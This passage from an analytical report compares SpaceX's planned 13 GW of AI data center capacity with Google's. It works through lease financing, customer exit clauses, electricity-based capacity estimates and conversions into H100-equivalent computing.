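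SemiAnalysis anticipated this objection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to help with vendor financing, in which a supplier lends the customer money or lets it pay later. Their evidence was indirect. SpaceX had seriously considered Google's TPUs and AMD's chips before Musk announced that it would use only Nvidia's, and the analysts inferred that Nvidia had probably offered better financial terms.

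SpaceX's outside financing apparently came from private lenders. Miller (2026) reports in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* that Apollo and Goldman Sachs led the deal, with commitments from affiliates of BlackRock and KKR. Apollo is to buy Vera Rubin GPUs from Nvidia and lease them to SpaceX. Miller mentions no money or guarantee from Nvidia, but notes that another chipmaker, Broadcom, backed a similar $36 billion deal for Anthropic. Nvidia may yet help SpaceX in some other way.

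The lease that SpaceX signed on 1 December has stricter terms than its October commitment. According to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), the lessor buys up to $51.3 billion of equipment in batches, and SpaceX pays 15 percent of each batch in advance. The October terms required no advance payment. SpaceX repays the rest over 19 quarters at about 8.28 percent interest. Once every batch is running, it would owe close to $3.2 billion a quarter at first, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

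(EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) describes the new deal as larger than earlier ones of $40 billion and $44 billion. All three are probably the same deal at different stages, since 85 percent of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion. Adding them up would more than double the money available.)

The lenders' $43.6 billion and a year of earnings at the third-quarter rate come to about $79 billion. SpaceX would still need at least $146 billion in 2027 from its cash reserves, faster growth or new loans. It can probably borrow more, but creditors have begun to ask for conditions. EconoTimes reports that they sought limits on a $32.1 billion SpaceX bond sale secured by Nvidia systems, which may be part of the $43.6 billion.

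Ehsan (2026) argues in *Wall Street Is Being Asked to Take Part of SpaceX’s $40 Billion* that investors in the chip financing take on a risk that SpaceX refuses, because newer chips could quickly make the hardware less valuable. The signed terms make this less convincing. SpaceX has to repay the full financed cost, and if it left early, it would owe the outstanding balance plus a penalty. The lenders would depend on the resale value of old GPUs mainly if SpaceX stopped paying, so most of the risk stays with SpaceX.

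### Five-year debts and 90-day customers

The second part of the SemiAnalysis reply is that early delivery carries a high price. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put it at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt per year for computing that arrives within three to five months of an order. They estimated that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300 chips by selling access to their models, which would be more than enough to pay SpaceX. But they estimated that an ordinary rental, at $3 per GPU per hour, brings in only about $12 billion per gigawatt per year.

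The time a gigawatt takes to earn back its cost, in months and before running costs, depends heavily on which price SpaceX gets:

| Cost per GW | Rent of $50 billion a year | Rent of $30 billion a year | Rent of $12 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| $34.5 billion | 8 | 14 | 35 |
| $50 billion | 12 | 20 | 50 |

The claim of a payback in under a year isn't quite true at SemiAnalysis's own cost per gigawatt, even at the highest rent. The claim works better with Cape Fear's costs. The analysts also assumed that SpaceX would rent out only half of the capacity it adds in 2027 and keep the rest for Grok and Cursor, so the rented half has to pay for both. (New Project Media reported in August that most future capacity would go to outside customers, which would help.)

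Anthropic's contract shows that at least one customer will pay such prices. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, or $15 billion a year for about 0.34 GW, which comes to $44 billion per gigawatt per year. Those payments would make up about half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue.

But Anthropic can end the contract on 90 days' notice. It would make 30 monthly payments from December 2026 to May 2029, a total of $37.5 billion, but SpaceX can count on only about three of them, or $3.75 billion. Google has the same right to leave. Three months of payments from both customers come to $6.5 billion, less than 3 percent of the lowest estimate for 2027. SpaceX owes rent on its leased chips for almost five years, whether or not anybody uses them.

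Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues treat the 90-day clause as a selling point. They thought Microsoft might take 3 GW at the top price, partly because such a contract would put no risk on Microsoft's balance sheet. They are probably right that the clause makes customers easier to win, but it does so by leaving the risk with SpaceX, which makes the contracts weak security for a lender.

*SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky* (Beyond The Hype, 2026) bases its bear case on these exits. The investment newsletter estimates that Grok needs only a few hundred megawatts, so the plan depends on outside customers, and it said on 20 October that SpaceX had found no large new customer since Anthropic and Google. It predicts that Google will leave within weeks or months and Anthropic sometime in 2027. It also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that demand for powered data center buildings will exceed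 supply only until the first quarter of 2028. After that, the newsletter argues, nobody will need to pay extra for SpaceX's computing, which runs on Nvidia chips while rivals use cheaper alternatives.

The predicted departures are guesses, and the newsletter offers no sign that either customer wants to leave. The argument about timing is stronger. On the growth paths above, 35 to 43 percent of the capacity SpaceX adds in 2027 arrives in the last quarter, so that capacity would earn scarcity prices for only a few months before the forecast shortage ends. However, the same SemiAnalysis article suggests that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, in which case SpaceX could still charge a premium because it rents out working GPUs.

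The argument is also hard to reconcile with Gerstner's. If the industry builds only 25 GW in 2027, computing remains scarce and SpaceX's customers have good reason to stay. Prices may fall if everyone builds on schedule, but that would show that large projects are feasible. A skeptic can hold both views only by expecting SpaceX to be late while its competitors are on time.

An Anthropic cancellation would threaten the 13 GW target more in early 2027 than late in the year. By late 2027, SpaceX would already have ordered most of the chips and would owe rent on the leased ones, so it would probably install them even if Anthropic left. A cancellation in early 2027 would leave SpaceX without its largest known customer while it still had to raise most of the year's money. At the ordinary rental price, Colossus 1 would bring in about $4 billion a year instead of $15 billion, and lenders would have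 a much lower estimate of what a SpaceX gigawatt can earn.

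## How much data center capacity Google has

Google publishes how much electricity its data centers use in a year, but not how many gigawatts of computers they can run. SemiAnalysis sells an estimate to subscribers, and the free part of its November article implies a total of about 13 GW without stating it.

Google contracted more than 12 GW of clean energy in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). That figure is the generating capacity of solar farms and other power projects, not the capacity of its data centers, and its closeness to 13 GW is a coincidence. Trellis puts Google's total clean energy contracts at more than 35 GW, about seven times what its data centers drew on average in 2025.

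The closest thing to a public figure from SemiAnalysis is a remark by Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, one of the three analysts behind the comparison, on Latitude Media's podcast *Catalyst*. He said that Anthropic had 1.5 GW at the end of 2025 and wanted more than 10 GW by 2027. It would therefore build more than 8 GW in two years, which he said was "the size of Google today". He spoke of the second half of 2026 as still to come, so he was probably speaking in the spring or early summer of that year.

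If Google had 8 to 9 GW then, it would have to add 4 to 5 GW in little more than half a year to reach 13 GW by the end of 2026. Its spending suggests a smaller increase. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter. If Alphabet spends as much in the fourth quarter, and a gigawatt costs Google between $34.5 billion (the upper bound from SpaceX's accounts) and $50 billion (SemiAnalysis's round figure), six months of spending would pay for 2 to 3 GW. Google would then end the year with 10 to 12 GW.

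Eliahou Ontiveros may have left out leased sites that the November estimate includes, or he may have been rounding for a podcast audience. His remark is still a reason to suspect that 13 GW is somewhat too high.

### How SemiAnalysis estimates capacity

SemiAnalysis adds up capacity site by site rather than relying on company announcements. Property records and permits show where a company is preparing to build, often before the company announces it. Satellite images then show construction progress, and software trained on such images speeds up the analysis.

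SemiAnalysis also uses the images to estimate each site's design capacity, by measuring the cooling equipment, the roof and the yard of backup generators. Cooling limits the load a building can support because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. For sites that already have electricity, SemiAnalysis also uses utility filings and power data obtained through public-records requests. Finally, it compares the capacity of each operator's sites with the power that the operator's chip deliveries would draw.

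The result is a figure for critical IT power. For example, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 1 GW at Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, about half of it for AI.

The method should work well for Google's own campuses, which are large and separate from other companies' buildings. It is probably less reliable for leased space, since the outside of a shared building doesn't show which tenant uses which hall. SemiAnalysis also built the dataset mainly to track demand from AI chips, and its customers care less about old sites full of ordinary servers than about new AI campuses.

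Firms that track data centers can disagree widely. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis answered that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting the buildings that developers were putting up for them. SemiAnalysis was defending its own product, but it had site-level images to support its count. Estimates of Google's existing capacity should differ less, because finished buildings are easier to count than half-built ones.

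### What "1999–2026" includes

Google's capacity "from 1999-2026" could mean its capacity at the end of 2026 or all the capacity it built in those years, including sites it has since closed. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* used the phrase "entire lifetime capacity", which suggests the total built.

SemiAnalysis probably meant the standing capacity. Its dataset starts in 2017, so it includes an older building only if Google was still using it then. The firm would need other records to add up all the construction since 1999. (The article appeared on 3 November, so even the standing total includes two months of forecast.)

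The two readings differ little because Google used to be small. It began in rented space and didn't open a large data center of its own until 2006, in The Dalles, Oregon. Electricity use is a rough measure of its growth since then. The figures for 2014 to 2024 come from TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. The 2025 figure is the 2024 figure plus the increase that New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* takes from Google's report.

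| Year | Data center electricity (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (estimate) | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 30.8 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 42.6 | 4.9 |

If Google's electricity use grew steadily between 2014 and 2020, it was about 7.6 TWh in 2017, or an average of 0.9 GW. Allowing for cooling and idle capacity, that implies 1.0 to 1.3 GW of critical IT power. Google has not closed all of those buildings since, but even if it had, the sum would exceed its standing capacity by only about a tenth of 13 GW.

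Critical IT power measures how much power a hall can supply to its equipment, so new servers in an old hall add nothing to it. Otherwise, replaced servers would matter much more, because a hall can go through several generations of machines.

Google's data centers used three times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2020. The increase in 2025 alone, 11.8 TWh, was almost three times their total use in 2014. Most of the capacity SpaceX would have to match was therefore added in the last six of Google's 28 years.

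### Checking 13 gigawatts against Google's electricity use

Google's electricity use offers a check that does not depend on SemiAnalysis. The calculation has four steps, and the last two need assumptions.

The starting point is consumption in 2025. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 42 TWh for the data centers, 38.4 percent more than in 2024. The 30.8 TWh of 2024 plus the increase of 11.8 TWh comes to 42.6 TWh, which fits both that growth rate and New Project Media's "exceeding 42". (Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) has growth of 37 percent, probably because it includes Google's offices.) At 8.76 TWh per gigawatt, the average facility power was

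42.6 ÷ 8.76 = 4.86 GW.

The second step removes cooling and other overhead by dividing by the PUE, which was 1.09 in 2024 and has probably changed little. Trellis reports that Google's data centers use 83 percent less overhead energy than the industry average, which implies a PUE of about 1.09 if the industry's is 1.5. The computers therefore drew an average of

4.86 ÷ 1.09 = 4.46 GW.

An error here would hardly matter. With a PUE of 1.15, the result would be only 5 percent lower.

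The third step converts average load into capacity, and it is the weakest. Google does not say what share of its critical IT power it uses on average. Some halls are waiting for chips, servers rarely draw their full rated power, and operators keep a reserve for busy hours. A fast-growing company also has more half-empty halls than a stable one. A range of 60 to 80 percent seems reasonable, and at 70 percent the capacity was

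4.46 ÷ 0.70 = 6.4 GW.

The fourth step brings this up to date. An average for 2025 describes roughly the middle of that year, 18 months before the end of 2026. If capacity kept growing at 38.4 percent a year, Google would end 2026 with

6.4 × 1.384^1.5 = 10.4 GW.

Growth could have been slower or faster. The lower case is 27 percent, the rate at which Google's electricity use grew in 2024. The upper case is 50 percent, because Alphabet's quarterly capital spending rose 44 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026. The table shows the estimated critical IT power at the end of 2026, in gigawatts, for each combination.

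| Average use of capacity | 27% growth a year | 38.4% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 70% | 9.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| 60% | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |

The range is 8.0 to 13.7 GW, so 13 GW is near the top. At 38.4 percent growth, Google would have 13 GW only if it used 56 percent of its capacity on average. That is possible for a company constantly opening new data halls, but 10 to 12 GW fits the electricity figures better.

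If Google's electricity total omits some leased data centers, Google's capacity is higher than the table shows. The total probably includes them, since Google's *2023 Environmental Report* shows that the company began including third-party data centers in its carbon-free energy figure for 2022.

SpaceX plans to add 11.6 GW between June 2026 and the end of 2027, which would be less than Google's total if Google has 13 GW, but more if Google has 10.4 GW. If Google has 11 GW, SpaceX's new construction would be enough to match it, without counting what xAI had installed earlier.

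### Other estimates

Wells Fargo's figures, published in February 2026, are much higher. The bank estimated that Alphabet had 15 GW at the end of 2025 and forecast 35 GW by 2028. If growth is steady, Google would have 20 to 22 GW at the end of 2026, and SpaceX's 13 GW would be about three fifths of that.

But the bank's 15 GW probably included more than critical IT power. Google's data centers were drawing about 5.7 GW at the end of 2025, including cooling, if their load had grown at the usual rate since the middle of the year. If all 15 GW were critical IT power, more than three fifths of it would have been idle.

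Wells Fargo's figures for all hyperscalers combined look equally high. It expected them to reach 98 GW in 2027 after adding 22 GW in 2026 and 27 GW in 2027, which implies 49 GW at the end of 2025. They had added about 20 GW in 2024 and 2025, so if they added half of that in each year, they had 39 GW at the end of 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the entire world's data centers at about 50 GW through 2024, and hyperscalers can hardly have owned almost four fifths of that. Wells Fargo may have included leased space that was not yet in service, or power that the companies had secured for later.

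Epoch AI has published two related estimates, but neither gives Google's total in gigawatts. One is that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers through 2025 would need about 30 GW. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other infrastructure. The result is facility power for the whole industry at full load, excluding servers without AI chips.

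Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own TPU chips. Epoch measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which do not convert directly into gigawatts.

Together, the two estimates give some indication of how fully Google uses its capacity. If a fifth of the 30 GW was for Google's chips, they would need 6 GW at full load. That is more than the 5.7 GW that all of Google's data centers were drawing, including the ones that run Search and YouTube. So either Google's share was smaller than a fifth or its chips run well below their rated power. The second possibility would make both the 60 percent row of the table and 13 GW more plausible.

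| Estimate | What it counts | Google at the end of 2026 (GW) | SpaceX's planned 13 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast remark plus six months of spending | Probably critical IT power | 10 to 12 | 108 to 130% |
| Electricity use | Critical IT power, probably with leased sites | 8.0 to 13.7 | 95 to 163% |
| SemiAnalysis's November article | Critical IT power, total only implied | About 13 | About 100% |
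| Wells Fargo, with steady growth | Probably something broader | 20 to 22 | 59 to 65% |

Google seems most likely to have a total of 10 to 13 GW of data center capacity. Only Wells Fargo's figure would clearly invalidate the comparison with SpaceX's plan, and it is also the hardest to reconcile with Google's electricity use.

### Leased, guaranteed and rented capacity

Google owns most of the data centers it uses. TrendForce's *CSPs Reshape Data Centers* (2026) reports that Google builds a high share of its capacity itself, and that its leases are rising quickly from a low base. In a lease, a developer owns the building and Google fills it with its own machines, so the leased space is also part of the capacity Google uses.

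SemiAnalysis could include or exclude leased data centers because its dataset separates owned from leased capacity. The phrase "Google's datacenter capacity" suggests that the November total includes them. If 2 GW of the 13 GW were leased, for example, Google itself would have built 11 GW, and SpaceX's plan would look larger by comparison.

Google has also guaranteed payments for data centers that Anthropic will use. Developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining have trouble borrowing against a tenant without a strong credit rating, so Google promises to cover the payments if the tenant fails to make them. In return, Anthropic fills the sites with Google's TPUs. On the podcast, Eliahou Ontiveros put these guarantees at $50 billion, for 4 to 5 GW. That capacity belongs in Anthropic's total, because Google neither owns the buildings nor runs its services in them. Counting it as Google's would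 raise Google's total by a third or more.

Under the SpaceX contract, by contrast, Google rents working chips in someone else's data center, apparently because of a temporary capacity shortage. In July, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that Google would use more third-party capacity as a "bridging strategy" while it built more of its own, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

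Google pays $920 million a month for the bridge capacity, or about $11 billion a year. For 110,000 chips, that is about $11.50 per chip per hour, nearly four times the $3 that SemiAnalysis uses as the ordinary rental price. It is also $50 billion to $72 billion per gigawatt per year, at or above the top of the range that SemiAnalysis thought SpaceX could charge. *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (Morales, 2026) states in its headline that SpaceX's projected data center revenue would exceed its combined 2025 revenue from Starlink, launches and AI.

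These chips should count toward SpaceX's total in a comparison of what the two companies have built, because SpaceX owns the site. If the comparison is of how much computing each company can use, they should count toward Google's total instead, and SpaceX's total should also exclude the capacity it rents to Anthropic.

The choice changes the gap between the two companies by only 0.3 to 0.4 GW. It does not affect the electricity check, which uses 2025 figures, because the service began in October 2026.

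### What Google is likely to add in 2027

In April, Alphabet expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Ashkenazi said that spending would "significantly increase" in 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If it rose by a third from the midpoint of that range, Alphabet would spend about $246 billion in 2027. That would buy 5 to 7 GW of capacity at $34.5 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

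(The result is rough in both directions. Some of the money replaces old servers or pays for sites that will open in 2028, while leased buildings add capacity without appearing in full in capital spending.)

The other forecasts range from less than 2 GW to 10 GW:

| Basis | Google's additions in 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 451 Research, growth of 55% by 2030 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Growth of 38.4%, from 10.4 or 13 GW | 4 to 5 |
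| Alphabet's spending, if it rises by a third | 5 to 7 |
| Wells Fargo, with steady growth | 6.5 to 7 |
| SemiAnalysis, spending of $300–500 billion | 6 to 10 |

The lowest forecast is from 451 Research, part of S&P Global. It expects Google's capacity to grow by more than 55 percent by 2030, which is less than 2 GW a year if spread evenly over four years. That is hard to believe after a year in which Google's electricity use grew by 38 percent. 451 Research's database may include only projects that are already known.

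The highest estimate is based on Google spending $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected in August. Even the bottom of that range is about 60 percent more than Alphabet planned to spend in 2026. Alphabet could borrow the money, but Gerut reports that the company already spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter.

The same firm had sounded less optimistic about Google in the spring. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) said that Google had secured more power than any other cloud provider, but that Amazon would add more capacity in 2025, 2026 and 2027. The firm did not see Google building enough capacity to serve its cloud customers, its AI research and its other businesses at once.

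Google can no longer change its 2027 capacity much. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October that the company plans infrastructure two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). On that schedule, Google made most of its 2027 decisions in 2024 and 2025. It also depends on utilities to deliver power on time. On-site generation supplied only 0.05 percent of its electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media. In the first half of 2026 Google bought the data center and energy business of Intersect Power, which develops power plants next to data centers, but few such sites are likely to open by the end of 2027.

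Google therefore seems most likely to add 4 to 7 GW. Starting from 10 to 13 GW, it would have 14 to 20 GW at the end of 2027. If SpaceX reached 13 GW on time, it would have 65 to 93 percent of Google's capacity, although it would have added roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as Google during the year.

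## Whether equal gigawatts mean equal computing

Google's power runs storage and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, while almost all of SpaceX's runs Nvidia systems. At 13 GW each, SpaceX would probably have one and a half to three times as much AI computing as Google. Hawkins's headline about "AI compute" may therefore turn out to be right, but gigawatts alone don't establish that, because AI computing also depends on which chips the two companies use and how much of Google's power goes to AI.

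### How power becomes computing

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations a machine can perform per second. For a fleet of accelerators, it is roughly

(power for AI systems ÷ all-in power per chip) × peak operations per chip × share of the peak achieved.

Newer chips usually perform more operations per watt. Nvidia's GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100 but needs 1.4 times as much power, including its share of the power used by the server and network. Part of the gain comes from the equipment around the chip, which takes a smaller share of the power in newer systems. Epoch AI estimates that the GPU takes about 48 percent of the computing equipment's power in an H100 system and 62 percent in a GB300 system.

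The number of operations also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. A chip calculates faster but less exactly with fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the speed. Comparing one company's 4-bit figure with another's 8-bit figure would make the first look about twice as good as it is, or more.

No real program reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Some rented chips also sit idle between jobs. Companies rarely publish the share of the peak they achieve.

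Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares mixed fleets of chips in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 H100s each, count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The unit leaves out the last term of the formula, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves in use.

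### One gigawatt of each chip

The figure for power per H100 comes from data on CoreWeave, which added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. At that rate, a gigawatt powers about 679,000 H100s. For the GB200 and GB300, Epoch AI starts from the rated power of a full Nvidia rack and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. For the TPUv7, it multiplies the chip's rated 960 watts by about 1.7.

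| Chip | All-in power (watts) | Chips per GW | 8-bit performance (H100 = 1) | H100 equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,472 | 679,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 million |
| GB200 | 2,080 | 481,000 | 2.53 | 1.22 million |
| GB300 | 2,258 | 443,000 | 2.53 | 1.12 million |
| TPUv7 | 1,700 | 588,000 | 2.3 | 1.35 million |
| Vera Rubin (assumed) | – | – | – | 1.12 to 1.85 million |

The range for Vera Rubin is an assumption. It runs from no more efficient than the GB300 to 65 percent more efficient, which is the gain the GB300 made over the H100. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways*, Musk said SpaceX was designing its own, radically simplified rack for these chips. The power each chip needs could therefore differ from what it needs in Nvidia's rack.

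The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives some idea of that power. Growing from 1.4 GW to 10 GW with two million GPUs would mean 4.3 kilowatts for each. At that draw, a Rubin GPU would have to do the work of 4.8 H100s just to equal the GB300 per watt, and of about 8 to reach the top of the range. (Musk's pace of 200,000 chips a month would then be just enough to add 10 GW in 2027. But "over two million" is a loose estimate, and a lower draw would mean more chips.)

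The TPUv7's lead over the GB300 is less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI took the factor of 1.7 from Nvidia's racks, not from measurements of Google's. If supporting equipment increased a TPU's power draw by the same proportion as an H100's, each TPU would draw about 2,000 watts in total, and a gigawatt of TPUs would provide 1.14 million H100 equivalents, practically the same as a gigawatt of GB300s.

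The 8-bit measure also misleadingly makes the GB300 look slightly worse than the older GB200, because it doesn't capture Nvidia's main improvements, which were to 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training models, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Answering users' requests often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory.

Each gigawatt SpaceX reports represents somewhat more chips than the table implies. Its registration statement lists 220 MW of "compute power" for 110,000 GB300s, or 2.0 kilowatts each. Epoch AI believes this figure covers the servers but not the rest of the computing equipment. If SpaceX defines nameplate compute the same way, 1 GW of it corresponds to 500,000 GB300s, or 1.26 million H100 equivalents.

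### How much AI computing each company owns

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About three quarters were TPUs and the rest were Nvidia GPUs.

Epoch AI bases the TPU count mainly on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. For the GPU count, it assigns Google about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue. That percentage is the weaker input because Epoch AI extrapolated it from analysts' estimates for 2024 and early 2025, and gave Amazon and Google the same share because it had little recent evidence to tell them apart.

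The interval may be too narrow because the model treats errors in the two parts as independent. If both were too high or too low together, the range would be 4.0 to 6.1 million.

Some of these chips were not running yet. Assuming installation takes 1.5 to 6 months, Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million H100 equivalents were in operation. This is the better figure to compare with SpaceX's, because Epoch AI counts SpaceX's chips only once they are running.

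| | H100 equivalents in operation | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2025 | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million |
| SpaceX, end of 2025 | 0.55 million | 0.55 to 0.71 million |
| SpaceX, mid-2026 | 1.4 million | not given |

Google therefore had about six times as much AI computing in operation as SpaceX at the end of 2025. SpaceX multiplied its computing by 2.5 over the next six months, but Google was growing too, and Epoch AI has no 2026 figure for Google.

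Epoch AI combines SpaceX's chip counts with satellite images. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100-generation GPUs and 30,000 newer ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the second complex at 1.11 million H100 equivalents, which corresponds to 440,000 GB200s and GB300s. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 MW of computers and the power plant about 900 MW, both close to the estimated 946 MW.

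The mid-2026 figure may be a little low. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at both complexes would draw 1.29 GW, or about 1.14 GW counting only the servers, but SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of nameplate compute. Another 50,000 to 130,000 GB300s could account for the difference, which would add 0.1 to 0.3 million H100 equivalents. Adding the 0.3 GW that SpaceX installed in the third quarter brings the total to between 1.7 and 2.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of September.

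(Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still had Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November, the same as in August. Either Epoch AI had not yet picked up the new chips, or some of the chips SpaceX counts as installed were not running.)

### What the two fleets run

Google and SpaceX got almost the same amount of computing per watt of AI equipment at the end of 2025. Google got about 0.99 million H100 equivalents from a gigawatt, and SpaceX got about 0.96 million. The important difference is the share of each company's power that goes to AI equipment.

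At 0.99 million per gigawatt, Google's operating AI chips needed about 3.5 GW at full load. The middle case of the electricity check puts Google's critical IT power at roughly 7.5 GW on the same date, so AI accounted for a little under half of it. The interval for the operating chips puts AI's share between 35 and 61 percent.

The other 4 GW includes the ordinary processors and disks behind Search, YouTube, Gmail and much of Google's cloud business. It also includes halls that still lacked equipment, and TPUs from before 2023, which Epoch AI does not count. The old TPUs can't add much computing, because the fleet Epoch AI counts more than tripled in 2025 alone.

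Google's AI chips do several kinds of work themselves. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to the cloud business in 2025. The other half runs products such as AI answers in Search and the selection of advertisements, and trains the Gemini models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. DeepMind also accounts for part of the cloud half, because businesses buy access to Gemini there. Epoch AI guesses that the lab uses 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other:

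0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46.

DeepMind would then use 46 percent of Google's AI computing, though Epoch AI's interval runs from 32 to 67 percent.

SpaceX's data centers have a much narrower purpose. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Google is the other large customer, and Reflection AI, an AI model startup, pays $150 million a month for a smaller share. SpaceX uses the rest for Grok and the models behind Cursor. The 13 GW excludes the ordinary servers that run SpaceX's social network, X, because nameplate compute counts only GPU systems.

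### AI computing at 13 gigawatts

Knuhtsen and colleagues compare SpaceX's plan for the end of 2027 with the capacity Google had built by the end of 2026. That capacity corresponds to about 7 to 9 million H100 equivalents of AI computing in operation, and two rough calculations support that range.

The first estimate is based on power. In 2025, the power needed by Google's operating AI chips rose by 2 to 2.5 GW. Google's total capacity grew by about as much, so nearly all the growth seems to have gone to AI. If Google ends 2026 with 10.4 to 13 GW after growing by 38.4 percent, it will have added 2.9 to 3.6 GW during the year. Filling that new capacity with TPUv7s would provide another 3.9 to 4.9 million H100 equivalents, for a total of 7.3 to 8.3 million.

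The second estimate uses chip deliveries. Some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs for 2026, and Anthropic is due to buy about 600,000 of them. The remaining 3.4 million would add 4.8 million H100 equivalents at the 2025 average of 1.4 per chip, or 7.8 million if all were TPUv7s. If Google also bought as much Nvidia computing as in 2025, it would own 10.6 to 13.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. If 69 percent of that were running, as at the end of 2025, Google would have 7.3 to 9.4 million in operation.

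SpaceX would have the equivalent of 3.2 to 3.7 million H100s if it ended 2026 with 3 GW and used GB300s for its remaining additions that year. Another 10 GW would add 11.2 million H100 equivalents at the GB300's efficiency, or 18.5 million if Vera Rubin chips were 65 percent more efficient. At 13 GW, SpaceX would have 14 to 22 million H100 equivalents, if Nvidia can deliver the chips.

SpaceX could miss its target by a wide margin and still match the AI computing power Google had a year earlier. It would need only 5 to 8.5 GW, depending on the chips and on Google's exact total. SpaceX could therefore meet BGR's version of the comparison more easily than the original one about data center capacity.

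Google could narrow the gap through higher utilization, the share of peak performance that its AI chips achieve in practice. To match the useful work SpaceX gets from its 13 GW, Google's utilization would have to be one and a half to three times as high as SpaceX's. Google designs its own chips and has years of experience with them, so some advantage in utilization is plausible. But SpaceX rents much of its capacity to Anthropic, which also knows how to run large clusters, so an advantage of that size seems unlikely.

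The result also depends on whether we count all the computing a company owns or only what its AI lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind at 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and SpaceX's lab at 0.62 million. If SpaceX keeps half of its 2027 additions for itself, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assumed, that half would be 5.6 to 9.3 million H100 equivalents. DeepMind would have 3.4 to 4.3 million at the end of 2026 if its share of Google's computing stayed at 46 percent.

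None of these figures covers every kind of computing. An H100 equivalent measures only AI arithmetic, so it excludes the processors and disks that run Search and store YouTube's videos. There is no sensible way to convert their capacity into GPUs, so "more compute than Google" has no definite meaning unless it refers to AI.

SpaceX's advantage could also disappear if one compares both companies at the end of 2027. If Google adds 4 to 7 GW that year and uses all of it for AI, it would gain 5 to 9 million H100 equivalents with TPUv7s, and up to 16 million if newer TPUs are 65 percent more efficient. Google would have 13 to 25 million at the end of 2027, against 14 to 22 million for SpaceX. Even if SpaceX builds everything on time, the two companies are about equally likely to have the most AI computing.

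## Whether the sites, power and chips can be ready by the end of 2027

In early December 2026, SpaceX had known sites for about 9 GW of data centers and prospective power for perhaps 7 GW of computers. If chips keep arriving at the late-2026 rate, it will have between 6 and 8 GW installed by the end of 2027. To reach 13 GW, it needs more sites, more chips and more power, which looks like the tightest constraint. It has to start most of the extra work by the middle of 2027, because data centers take months to build and fill with computers.

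### Sites

SpaceX treats its building plan as proprietary, so the best public count comes from satellite images and local records. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw 3.6 GW under construction in early November. Adding the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had installed by the end of September gives 5.3 GW. They had not seen work begin on the other 7.7 GW of the plan.

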